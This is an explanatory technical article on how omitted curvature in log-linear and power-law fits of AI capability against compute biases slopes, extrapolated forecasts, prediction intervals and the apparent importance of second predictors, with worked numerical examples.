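# Omitted nonlinear terms in log-linear scaling fits: effects on AI capability forecasts and on the choice of predictors

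## What does a log-linear capability fit assume?

AI models trained with more computation usually perform better, and a log-linear capability fit is the simplest way to quantify this relationship. For each model in a set, the forecaster records a capability measure, such as a test score, and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The forecaster then fits a straight line to capability against the logarithm of compute. The line summarises past progress, and extending it gives a forecast. Forecasters can replace compute with the volume of training data, the money spent, or the release date, which they use without taking its logarithm.

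This idea is widely held in the AI industry. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Research also supports the idea. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined many benchmark scores into one number per model, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures most of the variation between models. Within each family of models built to a common recipe, that number rose linearly with the logarithm of training FLOP, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) above 0.9.

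Fitting a straight line assumes a particular shape for the relation between compute and capability. If capability levels off as compute grows, or stays flat until compute passes some threshold, the fitted line lacks a term that the true relation contains. That omission can distort the slope, the forecast and the apparent importance of other variables in the model.

### The model and the missing term

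In symbols, the log-linear fit is

y = a + b·log₁₀(C) + error

where y is the capability measure, C is training compute, a is the intercept, and the error is scatter that averages zero at every level of compute. Multiplying C by ten adds exactly 1 to log₁₀(C), so b is the gain in capability per tenfold increase in compute. A doubling brings about 0.3 of b. Suppose b is 8 benchmark points. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP then adds 8 points, and going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ adds 8 more, at ten times the extra computation. Diminishing returns to each additional operation are therefore already part of the model. What the model excludes is any change in the return to each tenfold increase: b has to be the same for the smallest models, for the largest, and for any future model to which the forecaster extends the line.

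Writing x for log₁₀(C), a more general version of the relation is

y = a + b·x + g(x) + error

Here a + b·x is the best straight-line fit to the true curve over the observed models, and g, the omitted nonlinear term, is what remains after subtracting that line from the curve. Over those models, g averages zero and has no linear trend, because a and b absorb any constant offset or slope.

Two shapes of curve matter most for AI forecasts. In a levelling-off shape, the slope falls towards zero as compute grows. The best-fitting straight line then lies above the curve at both ends of the data and below it in the middle, so g is negative, then positive, then negative again. A threshold shape is nearly flat up to some level of compute and rises after it, which gives g the opposite signs. An S-shaped curve (sigmoid) has a threshold at the bottom and levels off at the top, and a forecaster may have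 models from only one part of it. Beyond the largest model, a straight line predicts too high if the curve is levelling off and too low if it is getting steeper.

### Log-linear, power-law and exponential forms

Three different relations appear as straight lines on suitably chosen axes, and discussions of AI progress often run them together.

| Form | Equation | Axes that make it straight | What stays constant |
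|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | y = a + b·log₁₀(C) | compute logged, y not | amount added to y per tenfold increase in compute |
| Power law | y = k·C^β | both logged ("log-log") | factor multiplying y per tenfold increase in compute |
| Exponential trend | y = k·e^(rt), with t the date | y logged, date not | factor multiplying y per year |

Terminology adds to the confusion, since statisticians also use "log-linear" for models in which the outcome carries the logarithm.

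The best-known power law in AI describes loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write it as L − L∞ = A·C^(−α), where C is compute and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess over the floor by 10^(−α), so with α near 0.15, a typical value for language models, it cuts the excess by about 30%. The straight line appears only after subtracting the floor, and only over the middle of the curve, between an early plateau where the model has learned little and a late one where almost nothing learnable remains.

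The time horizon has made exponential trends in release date familiar. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR regressed the logarithm of the 50% time horizon on release date for frontier models from 2019 to 2025, and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days.

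If compute grows by a constant factor each year, log C is linear in date, so an exponential trend in date looks the same as a power law in compute. The exponent is the trend's growth rate divided by that of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this relationship into a model that also includes better algorithms, assuming that algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments. Steady growth in both time horizon and compute then implies that time horizon is a power law in effective compute (raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). In this model, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

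### How the scale of y bends the line

Whether a relation is straight depends on how the analyst scales both the input and the outcome. Shifting or stretching the y-axis leaves a line straight, but any other change of scale bends it.

Whether a relation has a nonlinear term depends on the scale used for y, so a different choice of y can create the term or remove it. Test accuracy shows both cases. The log-odds of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. If a family of models gains one unit of log-odds with every tenfold increase in compute, its successive scores might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, which form a line in log-odds and a sigmoid in accuracy. If a family's accuracy instead climbs evenly from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points, its log-odds rise by 0.41, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81, so the relation curves upward in log-odds.

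Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, trace how this happens when loss turns into benchmark accuracy. Let L now stand for the excess loss. A model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) correctly with probability of about e^(−L). If an answer needs T correct tokens and the tokens are independent, accuracy is e^(−LT). Putting in the power law for loss gives

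accuracy = exp(−A·T·C^(−α))

This is a Gompertz curve, a lopsided sigmoid, when plotted against log C. When errors are rare, the error rate ε is close to LT, so log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(AT). This is a straight line in log C, on a scale engineers call the number of nines of reliability. The same models therefore show a power law in loss, a sigmoid in accuracy and, near the ceiling, a line in nines. The approximation fails at the bottom of the range, where ε is close to 1 and log(1/ε) hardly changes, so the plot begins with a flat stretch. Treating tokens as independent is also an idealisation.

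Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons of chess players or chatbots, are logarithms of an underlying strength. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if Elo is linear in log compute, strength is a power law in compute. The win rate against any fixed opponent still cannot exceed 100%.

Composite indices try to build a straight scale from many bounded ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the equation

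score = σ(s·(θ − d))

where σ is the logistic function, the standard sigmoid, θ is the capability of the model, d the difficulty of the benchmark and s its steepness. The fit used no information about compute or dates. The resulting capability of frontier models nevertheless rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. This is better evidence for linearity than a fit with the line built in, although the logistic function does part of the work: it fixes how many points of accuracy count as one unit of capability at each place on the scale, and another sigmoid would space the models somewhat differently. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, while noting that other quantities of interest need not be linear in it.

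Ho and colleagues mapped their capability index, θ, to METR's time horizon measurements with the formula horizon = exp(3.69·θ − 4.58), at an R² of 0.85. Under that formula, a steady rise of 0.55 units a year in the index multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. Much the same progress therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of the index and as an exponential curve on a chart of time horizon in hours. A plausible explanation for the exponential is that a long task is a chain of steps that each fail with probability ε, so the longest chain a system completes half the time is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Fogelson and colleagues use this argument to derive a power-law rise in time horizon from a power-law fall in errors.

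There is no good reason to treat any of these scales as the true one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. A forecaster with a definite question can often do without such a scale. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, wanted to predict benchmark scores. They fitted straight lines where the relationship was close to linear, from log compute or release date to an Elo rating or a principal component, and then used a sigmoid to convert the result into a score. All four lines had an R² above 0.91. This procedure keeps predicted scores from exceeding the benchmark's maximum, but it still assumes linearity in the first step.

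### Why forecasters choose lines

Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models covering six years, and a two-parameter exponential already fit them with an R² of at least 0.96. They considered richer curves but judged that extra parameters were more likely to overfit the sample than to improve predictions. One candidate, a double exponential, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case. Another, a logistic curve in date, looks almost exactly like an exponential in its early part, so a forecaster who has seen no slowdown cannot tell whether or when a plateau will come.

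Statistical theory gives this preference some support. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the squared bias from using a wrong form, and the variance from estimating parameters on a limited sample. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) uses this decomposition to show that a wrong model can predict better than the correct one. Fitting a straight line to a gently curved trend adds a little bias but may reduce error from variance by more. The reduction in variance is largest when the sample is small and noisy, and the bias grows with the curvature.

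A high R² is much weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it appears. A straight line fitted to noiseless data from y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, has an R² of 0.94, even though the curve's true slope at the right-hand edge is twice the fitted one. Almost any steadily rising curve will produce a high R². Whitfill and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they compared time horizon with training compute on log-log axes in two model families. A fit with a single shared slope had an R² of 0.906 even though the points levelled off at the top. That levelling off may partly reflect how the developers trained the larger models. Small samples inflate R² further. When Ho and colleagues used individual benchmarks to predict time horizon, a difficult mathematics test reached an R² of 0.97 on about ten models, compared with a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks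 that had enough data to try. They cautioned that the 0.97 might be due more to the small number of models than to the test.

### Three uses of a fit

How much an omitted nonlinear term matters depends on what the fit is for. Shmueli distinguishes models by whether they summarise data compactly (descriptive), predict new observations (predictive) or test causal claims (explanatory). AI forecasters do all three, often with the same regression.

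"Time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025" can be a good description of past growth even if growth was somewhat slower at the start and faster at the end, since an average rate is still informative. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to forecast that a one-month time horizon would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031. For this forecast, the average past rate matters less than the rate at the end of the data and after it.

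The third use is identifying which predictors matter, such as compute, release date, parameter count or a benchmark score. This can mean asking which variables have a causal effect or, more modestly, which ones improve a forecast. Release date and compute have risen together, so either one fits the past well, but their forecasts diverge once compute growth changes. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon in 2033 from a compute-based trend, compared with 2029 from the simple date trend. Omitting curvature can cause an error that is hard to see, because a second predictor correlated with the missing curvature may appear to explain its effect.

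### Inside and outside the observed range

A prediction lies inside the observed range if the fit includes models on both sides of it. For example, when an analyst estimates a mid-sized model's score from those of smaller and larger models, the neighbouring points limit how wrong a straight line can be. Extrapolation is prediction at input values beyond those in the data. Forecasts of frontier AI are nearly always extrapolations, since the next frontier model will have a later date than any in the sample and usually more compute. A prediction can also be an extrapolation in date but not in compute, as with a small model due next year whose compute is within the observed range.

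Even if the line is exactly right, uncertainty grows with distance from the data. For an ordinary regression on n models, the variance of the estimated line at a point x₀ is

σ²·[1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where σ² is the variance of the scatter and x̄ is the average of the observed inputs xᵢ. The second term rises with the square of the distance from x̄. Zhao and Ren draw the corresponding band for a power law in loss, widening as the forecast moves away from the pilot runs, and they note that its width is conditional on the floor and on the power law itself. The same holds for a log-linear fit. Its error band covers uncertainty about a and b and leaves out uncertainty about g, so a forecaster can report a narrow band around a line that the true curve is about to leave.

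## What happens to the slope and the forecast when curvature is left out?

When a forecaster fits a straight line to a curved relation by least squares, the slope is an average of the curve's steepness over the models in the sample, so it depends on which models are sampled. The forecast error due to curvature grows quickly as the forecast extends beyond the largest model in the sample, and adding more models of the same sizes does not reduce it.

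### The slope depends on which models are in the sample

Let m(x) be the average capability of models with log-compute x. As the number of models grows, the least-squares slope converges on

b* = Cov(x, m(x)) / Var(x)

where the covariance and variance describe the population of models from which the forecaster samples. The line with this slope comes closest to m(x) in average squared distance, and each stretch of x counts in proportion to the number of models in it. Statisticians call b* the pseudo-true slope, because the fit converges on it even though no straight line is true. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, treated least squares as an approximation of this kind.

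If m(x) is a straight line, b* is the same for every sample of models. In *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), Buja, Berk and colleagues show that the converse also holds, so the slope depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence.

Hansen, in *Econometrics*, illustrates the problem with two groups that lie on the same curve, m(x) = 2x − x²/6. The inputs average 2 in the first group and 4 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.33 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. An analyst who compared the two fits would conclude that x matters twice as much in the first group, although the curve is the same. Two AI evaluators could disagree in the same way if one tested mostly small open models and the other mostly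 frontier models. Likewise, the slope may change as new models arrive only because the sample has moved along a fixed curve.

The slope is also a weighted average of the curve's local slopes. This is a standard result, which Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves in a short lemma. The weights are never negative, and they peak near the mean of x. For scores y₁ to y₄ at four evenly spaced values of x, one unit apart, the slope works out as

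0.3·(y₂ − y₁) + 0.4·(y₃ − y₂) + 0.3·(y₄ − y₃)

When many models are spread evenly over a range, a log-linear fit gives almost no weight to the local slope at the very top of the range. A forecast depends heavily on that slope because extrapolation starts there.

The fitted line also varies by chance, depending on which points are sampled. Buja and colleagues draw two sets of five points from the same curve, without noise, and get two different lines. They would get the same line from both sets if the relation were straight. Curvature is also hard to notice in a narrow sample, because a short piece of almost any smooth curve is nearly straight.

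### How far the line misses

The simplest curved relation is m(x) = a + b·x + q·x². Measure x from the middle of the observed range, and suppose that the models spread evenly from −h to h. Then x and x² have zero covariance, because x² takes the same values on both sides of zero, and the fitted slope is exactly b, the slope of the curve at the midpoint. The line must also match the average height of the curve. Since x² averages h²/3 over the range, the line's intercept is a + q·h²/3. Subtracting the line from the curve leaves

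truth − line = q·(x² − h²/3)

For a quadratic, the omitted nonlinear term is −q·h²/3 in the middle of the data, crosses zero at about 0.58h on either side, and reaches 2q·h²/3 at the edges. At x = 2h it is 11q·h²/3, which is 5.5 times its value at the edge, and at x = 3h it is 13 times the edge value.

For example, suppose benchmark scores come from models that span four orders of magnitude of compute, so h = 2, and q is −0.5 points. Within the data, the line stays within 1.3 points of the curve, an error that ordinary scatter would easily hide. Two orders of magnitude beyond the largest model, the line is 7.3 points too high. The same algebra applies to a trend in release date, with x measured in years.

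A straight-line forecast is too high if the true curve levels off and too low if it gets steeper. This holds for any curve that bends the same way from the smallest model to the forecast point.

Canale's proof for the accelerating case applies to any upward-bending curve, not just quadratics. The gap between the curve and the fitted line (curve minus line) also bends upwards. Least squares makes the gaps at the data points sum to zero and have no linear trend, so the gap must be zero or positive at both ends of the data. The fitted slope is an average of the curve's local slopes, so it cannot exceed the local slope at the top end, and the gap cannot shrink as x increases further. Turning the curve upside down gives the proof for the levelling-off case.

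An S-shaped curve changes its direction of bend, so a forecaster working from the lower part of one can make errors in both directions.

### A worked example with a logistic curve

Suppose a benchmark score follows the logistic curve

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5·(x − 24)))

with x = log₁₀ of training compute. The score is 0.50 at 10²⁴ FLOP and has a ceiling of 1. A forecaster has one model at each of x = 21, 22, 23 and 24, with no measurement error, so the scores are 0.01, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.50. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.160, or 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and an R² of 0.86.

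| x | Forecast from the line | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 27 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 28 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The next tenfold increase in compute adds 32 points, twice what the line predicts, so the first forecast is far too low. The curve then flattens while the line continues to rise by 16 points per step. The two cross a little beyond x = 27.5, after which the forecast is too high and soon impossibly high.

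The error also changes sign if the forecaster refits the line as larger models appear. The next table shows one-step-ahead forecasts from a line refitted each time to the four most recent models.

| Models at x = | Fitted slope | Forecast for next x | True score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23 | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 21 to 24 | 0.160 | 0.59 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 22 to 25 | 0.263 | 1.04 | 0.95 | +0.09 |
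| 23 to 26 | 0.263 | 1.27 | 0.99 | +0.28 |
| 24 to 27 | 0.160 | 1.22 | 1.00 | +0.22 |

The fitted slope more than quadruples and then falls, even though the underlying curve never changes. Someone following these updates might look for a cause of the apparent speed-up, such as a better training method, when none exists. The fits on 21 to 24 and on 24 to 27 have the same slope and R² because the logistic curve is symmetric about x = 24. But the first forecast is 23 points too low and the second is 22 points too high, so a forecaster cannot use the slope or R² to predict the direction of the error.

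Converting the scores to log-odds would eliminate the error, but only because the example was generated from a logistic curve. A more flexible curve would also fit the four points better, but it would not necessarily forecast better.

### How much each point moves the forecast

A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weights depend only on the values of x. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use this fact to trace how an error in a small model's loss affects the prediction for a large one. They treat a scaling law as a log-log fit with u as the logarithm of scale. If there are K scales with mean ū, the weight of scale j in a forecast at u₀ is

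wⱼ = 1/K + (u₀ − ū)·(uⱼ − ū) / Σ(uₖ − ū)²

If the logged loss at scale j is off by ε, the logged forecast shifts by wⱼ·ε. For four evenly spaced scales, the weights are as follows.

| Forecast distance beyond the largest scale | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two steps | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Four steps | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

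The weights always sum to 1. One step ahead, an error in the largest model's value shifts the forecast by the same amount. An error in the smallest model's value shifts it by half the error in the opposite direction, and an error in the second-smallest model's value has no effect. Four steps ahead, an error in the largest model's value shifts the forecast by nearly twice the error.

The same weights apply to any straight-line fit, whether or not the analyst has logged the outcome. They reproduce the first forecast in the logistic example: −0.5·0.011 + 0.5·0.182 + 0.500 = 0.586. They also show why a line cannot reproduce curvature. If the four scales are at u = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the true relation includes a term q·u², the forecast at u = 5 misses by 5q even if every measurement is perfect, because the weighted sum of the u² values (1, 4, 9 and 16) is 20, whereas the true value of u² is 25.

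Measurement errors in scaling experiments can also be systematic. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the training configurations they tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tunes models of every size with the same modest effort will therefore tend to record losses that are too high for the smallest models. Because the smallest scale has a negative weight in the forecast, this error makes the predicted loss for a large model too low.

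The formula is exact only for a straight line in logs. Loss also has a floor, and Lourie and colleagues argue that the fit behaves similarly when that floor has to be estimated. They compared independent fits, each from 128 runs at every scale from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, where the forecasts mostly reflected each fit's estimate of the floor, and those estimates were very different. This divergence is sampling error in a model of suitable form, and it adds to any bias from using the wrong form.

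### One power law fitted to a sum of power laws

A log-log fit has an omitted nonlinear term whenever the quantity of interest is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Canale encounters this problem when studying the "alignment burden", the effort that a training method needs to bring a model up to a fixed safety target. If each type of risk r contributes a burden of aᵣ·N^(αᵣ) for a model of size N, the total is

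F(N) = Σ aᵣ·N^(αᵣ), with every aᵣ positive

On log-log axes, the local slope of F is the average of the exponents αᵣ, weighted by each risk's share of the total. As N grows, the risks with larger exponents take up a larger share, so the average rises. Canale shows that the average rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which is zero only if they are all equal. The log-log curve therefore bends upwards everywhere, and by the sign rule a single power law fitted to small models under-predicts the burden of every larger model.

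Canale illustrates the size of the effect with a toy model with invented parameters. In one version, a fit to small models gives an exponent of 0.91, while the total burden of the risks that developers detect and correct eventually grows with an exponent of 1.15. An exponent above 1 means that the burden outgrows a budget proportional to model size, which the fit fails to predict. The theorem holds only for positive sums of pure power laws. If some contributions saturate or disappear at scale, a fit to small models can give an overestimate instead.

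Canale measured a similar bend in real models when training Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct risky stated dispositions. The compute needed grew with an exponent of 0.48 over the whole range, but the local slopes rose towards 1 among the larger models. A mixture of power laws would produce this bend, but other mechanisms could too, and the evidence comes from one model family and one training method per risk.

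The result also applies to training loss, because a constant floor is a power law with an exponent of zero. Suppose loss has a floor of 1.7 and an excess above it that starts at 1.0 and shrinks with an exponent of 0.15. A forecaster measures total loss at four scales, each ten times the last, and fits a log-log line without subtracting the floor. Three orders of magnitude beyond the largest scale, the line predicts a loss of 1.55, which no model could reach because it is below the floor. The true loss is 1.83. The forecast is therefore too optimistic, as it also is when a fit under-predicts a safety burden.

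### Why prediction intervals miss the bias

The usual 95% prediction interval for a new model extends about two standard deviations either side of the forecast in large samples, and further in small ones. The standard deviation is calculated by adding the variance of the model's own scatter around the line to the variance of the fitted line, and neither variance accounts for the gap between the line and the true curve.

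The calculation includes curvature only through s, the estimated scatter around the line, and so treats it as noise. Buja and colleagues describe this as the central mistake of ignoring misspecification in a linear regression. In the quadratic example, the estimated residual variance is the true noise variance plus 4q²h⁴/45. If the true scatter is 3 points, with h = 2 and q = −0.5 as before, curvature raises s only from 3.00 to 3.06. The interval therefore barely widens, although the forecast two orders of magnitude beyond the data is 7.3 points too high.

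More data in the same range makes the interval less reliable. With 12 models, the interval at that point extends roughly 10 points either way and contains about two-thirds of new models, instead of the intended 95%. With 120 models, it extends 6.4 points either way and contains fewer than 40%. The line's typical error in estimating the curve barely falls, from about 8 points to 7.4, because the extra models reduce only the random part of that error.

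The same thing happens in the logistic example. With four models, the interval for the score at x = 25 runs from −0.10 to 1.27, which covers every possible score, including the true one of 0.82. With 25 models at each of the four scales, still without noise, the line doesn't move, but the interval narrows to 0.44–0.73 and no longer contains the true score.

Robust standard errors measure uncertainty about the best line for the sampled inputs, not the distance between that line and the curve. The "sandwich" estimator, which Buja and colleagues trace to White, computes them from the actual pattern of residuals and remains valid in large samples when the relation is curved or the noise is uneven. In a regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that it raised the standard error for the percentage of industrial land from 0.32 to 0.59 and lowered the standard error for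 median income from 0.19 to 0.11.

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, divided prediction error into "variance error", which comes from sampling, and "bias error", which comes from fitting the wrong model. They asked where an experimenter should place measurements to predict well between −1 and 1 when fitting a line to a relation that is really quadratic. If only variance mattered, the measurements should be as far apart as possible. If only bias mattered, their root-mean-square distance from the centre should be 0.58. When the two errors contribute equally, the best distance is 0.62, almost the same as when variance is ignored. Box and Draper suggested that a designer who had to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore sampling variation. Their calculation covers predictions inside the region of interest. The case for attending to bias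 is stronger outside it, because the squared bias from omitting the quadratic term grows with the fourth power of distance, while the variance grows only with the square.

Forecasters can choose how far back to fit, though they rarely control which models exist. In the quadratic example, discarding the smaller half of the range cuts the bias at the same forecast point from 7.3 points to 4.3. It also halves the number of models and puts the forecast point further from the data relative to their spread, which raises the variance of the fitted line at that point more than fourfold. If the forecaster starts with 12 models, the two effects nearly cancel, and the typical error stays close to 8 points. With 120 models, the typical error falls from 7.4 points to 4.8. More data can therefore help indirectly, by keeping the variance low enough for a shorter window to reduce the error.

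### A wrong form in scaling practice

The same mechanism affects a method for deciding how large a model to train, which Google DeepMind introduced and Meta, DeepSeek and others have used. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this method in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. For each of several compute budgets, researchers train models of different sizes, fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size, and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They then fit a power law through the best sizes and extrapolate it to a much larger budget.

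The true loss curve is lopsided, and a parabola omits the terms that make it so. Czech and colleagues fitted parabolas to noise-free data generated from a published loss formula and still got the wrong scaling law. The law's intercept was off by 0.3% when the sampled sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1% when they ranged from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. The exponent remained correct because the parabola's lowest point shifted by the same factor at every budget.

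The discrepancy was larger in real data. Czech and colleagues reanalysed Meta's published experiments for Llama 3 and extrapolated to the budget of its largest model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parabola method gave an optimal amount of training data about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full loss formula did. Czech and colleagues estimated that using this amount would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). This estimate assumes that the direct fit is correct, which it may not be. The curve's asymmetry also explains little of the gap, since in a simulation based on Llama 3's nearly symmetric loss formula, the parabola method wasted only 0.2% of the compute, even with deliberately off-centre samples. Most of the discrepancy came from budgets at which Meta's sampled sizes lay to one side of the optimum or showed too little curvature to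 locate it. After they removed those budgets, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

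## How can left-out curvature make the wrong predictors look important?

When a forecaster adds a second predictor to a log-linear fit, least squares can use it to approximate the curvature that the straight line leaves out. The second predictor then looks important even if it has no effect on capability. Leaving out the curvature can also make a predictor with a real effect look useless.

### The bias in a second predictor's coefficient

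Let c be log-compute, measured from any convenient starting point, and let z be a second predictor. Suppose the truth is

y = f(c) + γ·z + error

where f is a curve and γ is the effect of z. The forecaster regresses y on c and z, so c enters only as a straight line. As before, the curve splits into its best straight line and the omitted nonlinear term: f(c) = a + b·c + g(c).

Least squares gives z the same coefficient as a two-step calculation (the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem). The first step regresses z on c and keeps the residual z*, which is what remains of z after removing a line in c. The second step regresses y on z* alone, giving Cov(z*, y)/Var(z*). By construction z* is uncorrelated with a + b·c, and it is also uncorrelated with the error, while Cov(z*, z) equals Var(z*). In a large sample this leaves

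coefficient on z = γ + Cov(z*, g(c)) / Var(z*)

The second term is the bias. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, derives a more general version that shows its source. The residual z* is the sum of Δ(c), the gap between the average z at each level of c and the linear fit of z on c, and the scatter around that average. The scatter is unrelated to g(c), so the bias equals Cov(Δ(c), g(c))/Var(z*). A purely linear relation between z and compute therefore causes no bias. The bias arises when z and capability both curve with compute in similar ways.

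In one of Kunievsky's simulations, a predictor T that has no effect on the outcome gets a coefficient of −0.512 when the outcome is regressed on T and a control variable X. X is uniform between 0 and 5, T follows sin(X) plus noise, and the outcome follows sin²(X) + X² plus noise. With a million observations per run, the coefficient varied by only about 0.002 between runs. In another simulation, T has a true effect of 1 but an estimated effect of 2.

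### Worked example: c and c²

Suppose the true relationship is y = 10c − c² with no noise, and there is one model at each of c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second predictor z happens to equal c² in these models but has no effect of its own.

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| g(c) | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| z* | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

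The best line in c alone is y = 2 + 6c, with an R² of 0.96. Since g is exactly −z*, the bias formula gives z a coefficient of −1. The regression on both predictors is y = 10c − z, which fits perfectly.

The true value at c = 6 is 24. The forecast from the regression depends on what z does between now and then.

| Model | z at c = 6 | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in c only | not used | 38 | +14 |
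| c and z, with z still tracking c² | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| c and z, with z stuck at 16 | 16 | 44 | +20 |

As long as z keeps tracking c², the irrelevant predictor improves the forecast by supplying the missing curvature. Once z stops tracking c², the forecast is worse than it would have been without z. Adding z raised the coefficient on c from 6 to 10, and if z stalls, it no longer offsets that increase. In this example, z has to reach at least 22 for the two-predictor forecast to do as well as the plain line.

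A stand-in that is almost linear in compute can cause larger errors. If z had been c + 0.1c², the perfect fit would be y = 20c − 10z, with two large coefficients that nearly offset each other. If z then stayed at its last value of 5.6, the forecast at c = 6 would be 64.

A backtest would not have exposed the problem. When fitted to c = 0 to 3, the two-predictor model forecasts 24 at c = 4, which is correct, while the line alone forecasts 29. z looks useful in the backtest because its link with compute holds throughout the data.

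### When the bias vanishes

If the average of z given c is a straight line in c, then Δ(c) is zero, and so the bias is zero for every curve f. This condition holds when c and z are jointly normal. Brannath and Scharpenberg (2014) prove in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specifications* that the condition is also necessary, because if the average bends at all, some curve f gives an irrelevant z a non-zero coefficient.

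Their counterexample uses skewed predictors. X₁ has an exponential distribution, X₂ is a weighted sum of X₁ and an independent exponential variable, and the outcome depends only on X₂². The average of X₂ is linear in X₁, but the average of X₁ is not linear in X₂, and the second relationship matters when X₂ is the control. When the two predictors have a correlation of 0.8, their formula implies a coefficient of 0.32 for X₁, even though X₁ has no effect on the outcome. An analyst who checked only how X₂ varies with X₁ would see a straight line and miss the problem. Kunievsky advises plotting the predictor of interest against the controls, and warns that taking the logarithm of one variable without changing the others can create the problem.

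The bias also vanishes if both relations are curved but the curves have unrelated shapes. Gelman (2024), in *Bias Remaining After Adjusting for Pre-Treatment Variables*, encountered this while trying to show students that a linear adjustment leaves a bias. In his simulation, x is a test score spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the chance of treatment rises with x from about 27% to 73% along a logistic curve. The true treatment effect is 0.5. When the outcome also depended on 0.3x², which the regression omitted, the average estimate over 1,000 runs was 0.498. With 0.3x³ instead, it was 0.500. A bias appeared only when he raised the cubic term to 10x³, which gave an average of 0.475.

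The formula explains why even strong curvature in the outcome barely changed the estimated effect. The treatment curve's deviation from a straight line is antisymmetric about x = 0, so it has no covariance with a squared term. It has some covariance with a cubic term, but the treatment curve stays within one percentage point of its best-fitting line over this range. A cubic term that moved the outcome by 20 units therefore shifted the estimated effect by only 0.025. Severe curvature in the outcome causes little bias if the second predictor's relationship to the control is nearly linear.

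A forecaster can also remove g altogether when the control takes only a few distinct values. For example, with AI models at three compute levels, a separate intercept for each level can reproduce any curve through them. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, calls a regression model saturated when it has as many parameters as there are averages to estimate, and notes that functional form becomes a concern once a control is continuous.

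### Relevant predictors can disappear

The bias can cancel a real effect as well as create a false one. If we change the example so that z does matter, with γ = 1, the true relationship becomes y = 10c − c² + z. Since z equals c² in the data, the observed values are exactly 10c. The regression therefore gives z a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0, and any selection method would drop it. If z then stalls at 16 while c rises to 6, the true value is 40 but the forecast is 60.

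In this extreme case z and c² are identical, so no analysis of the same data could tell their effects apart. If z also varied for reasons unrelated to compute, a regression that included c² could separate them.

Omitted curvature in compute can also make a correctly modelled predictor look unimportant. Suppose z has a straight-line effect and is independent of compute. The estimate of γ is still right on average, but leaving g(c) out of the regression adds it to the scatter, which raises the residual variance from σ² to σ² + Var(g). In the worked example, Var(g) is 2.8. If the true noise variance is 1, the standard error of z's coefficient nearly doubles, and a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) that should be about 3 falls to about 1.5, below the usual cutoff of about 2.

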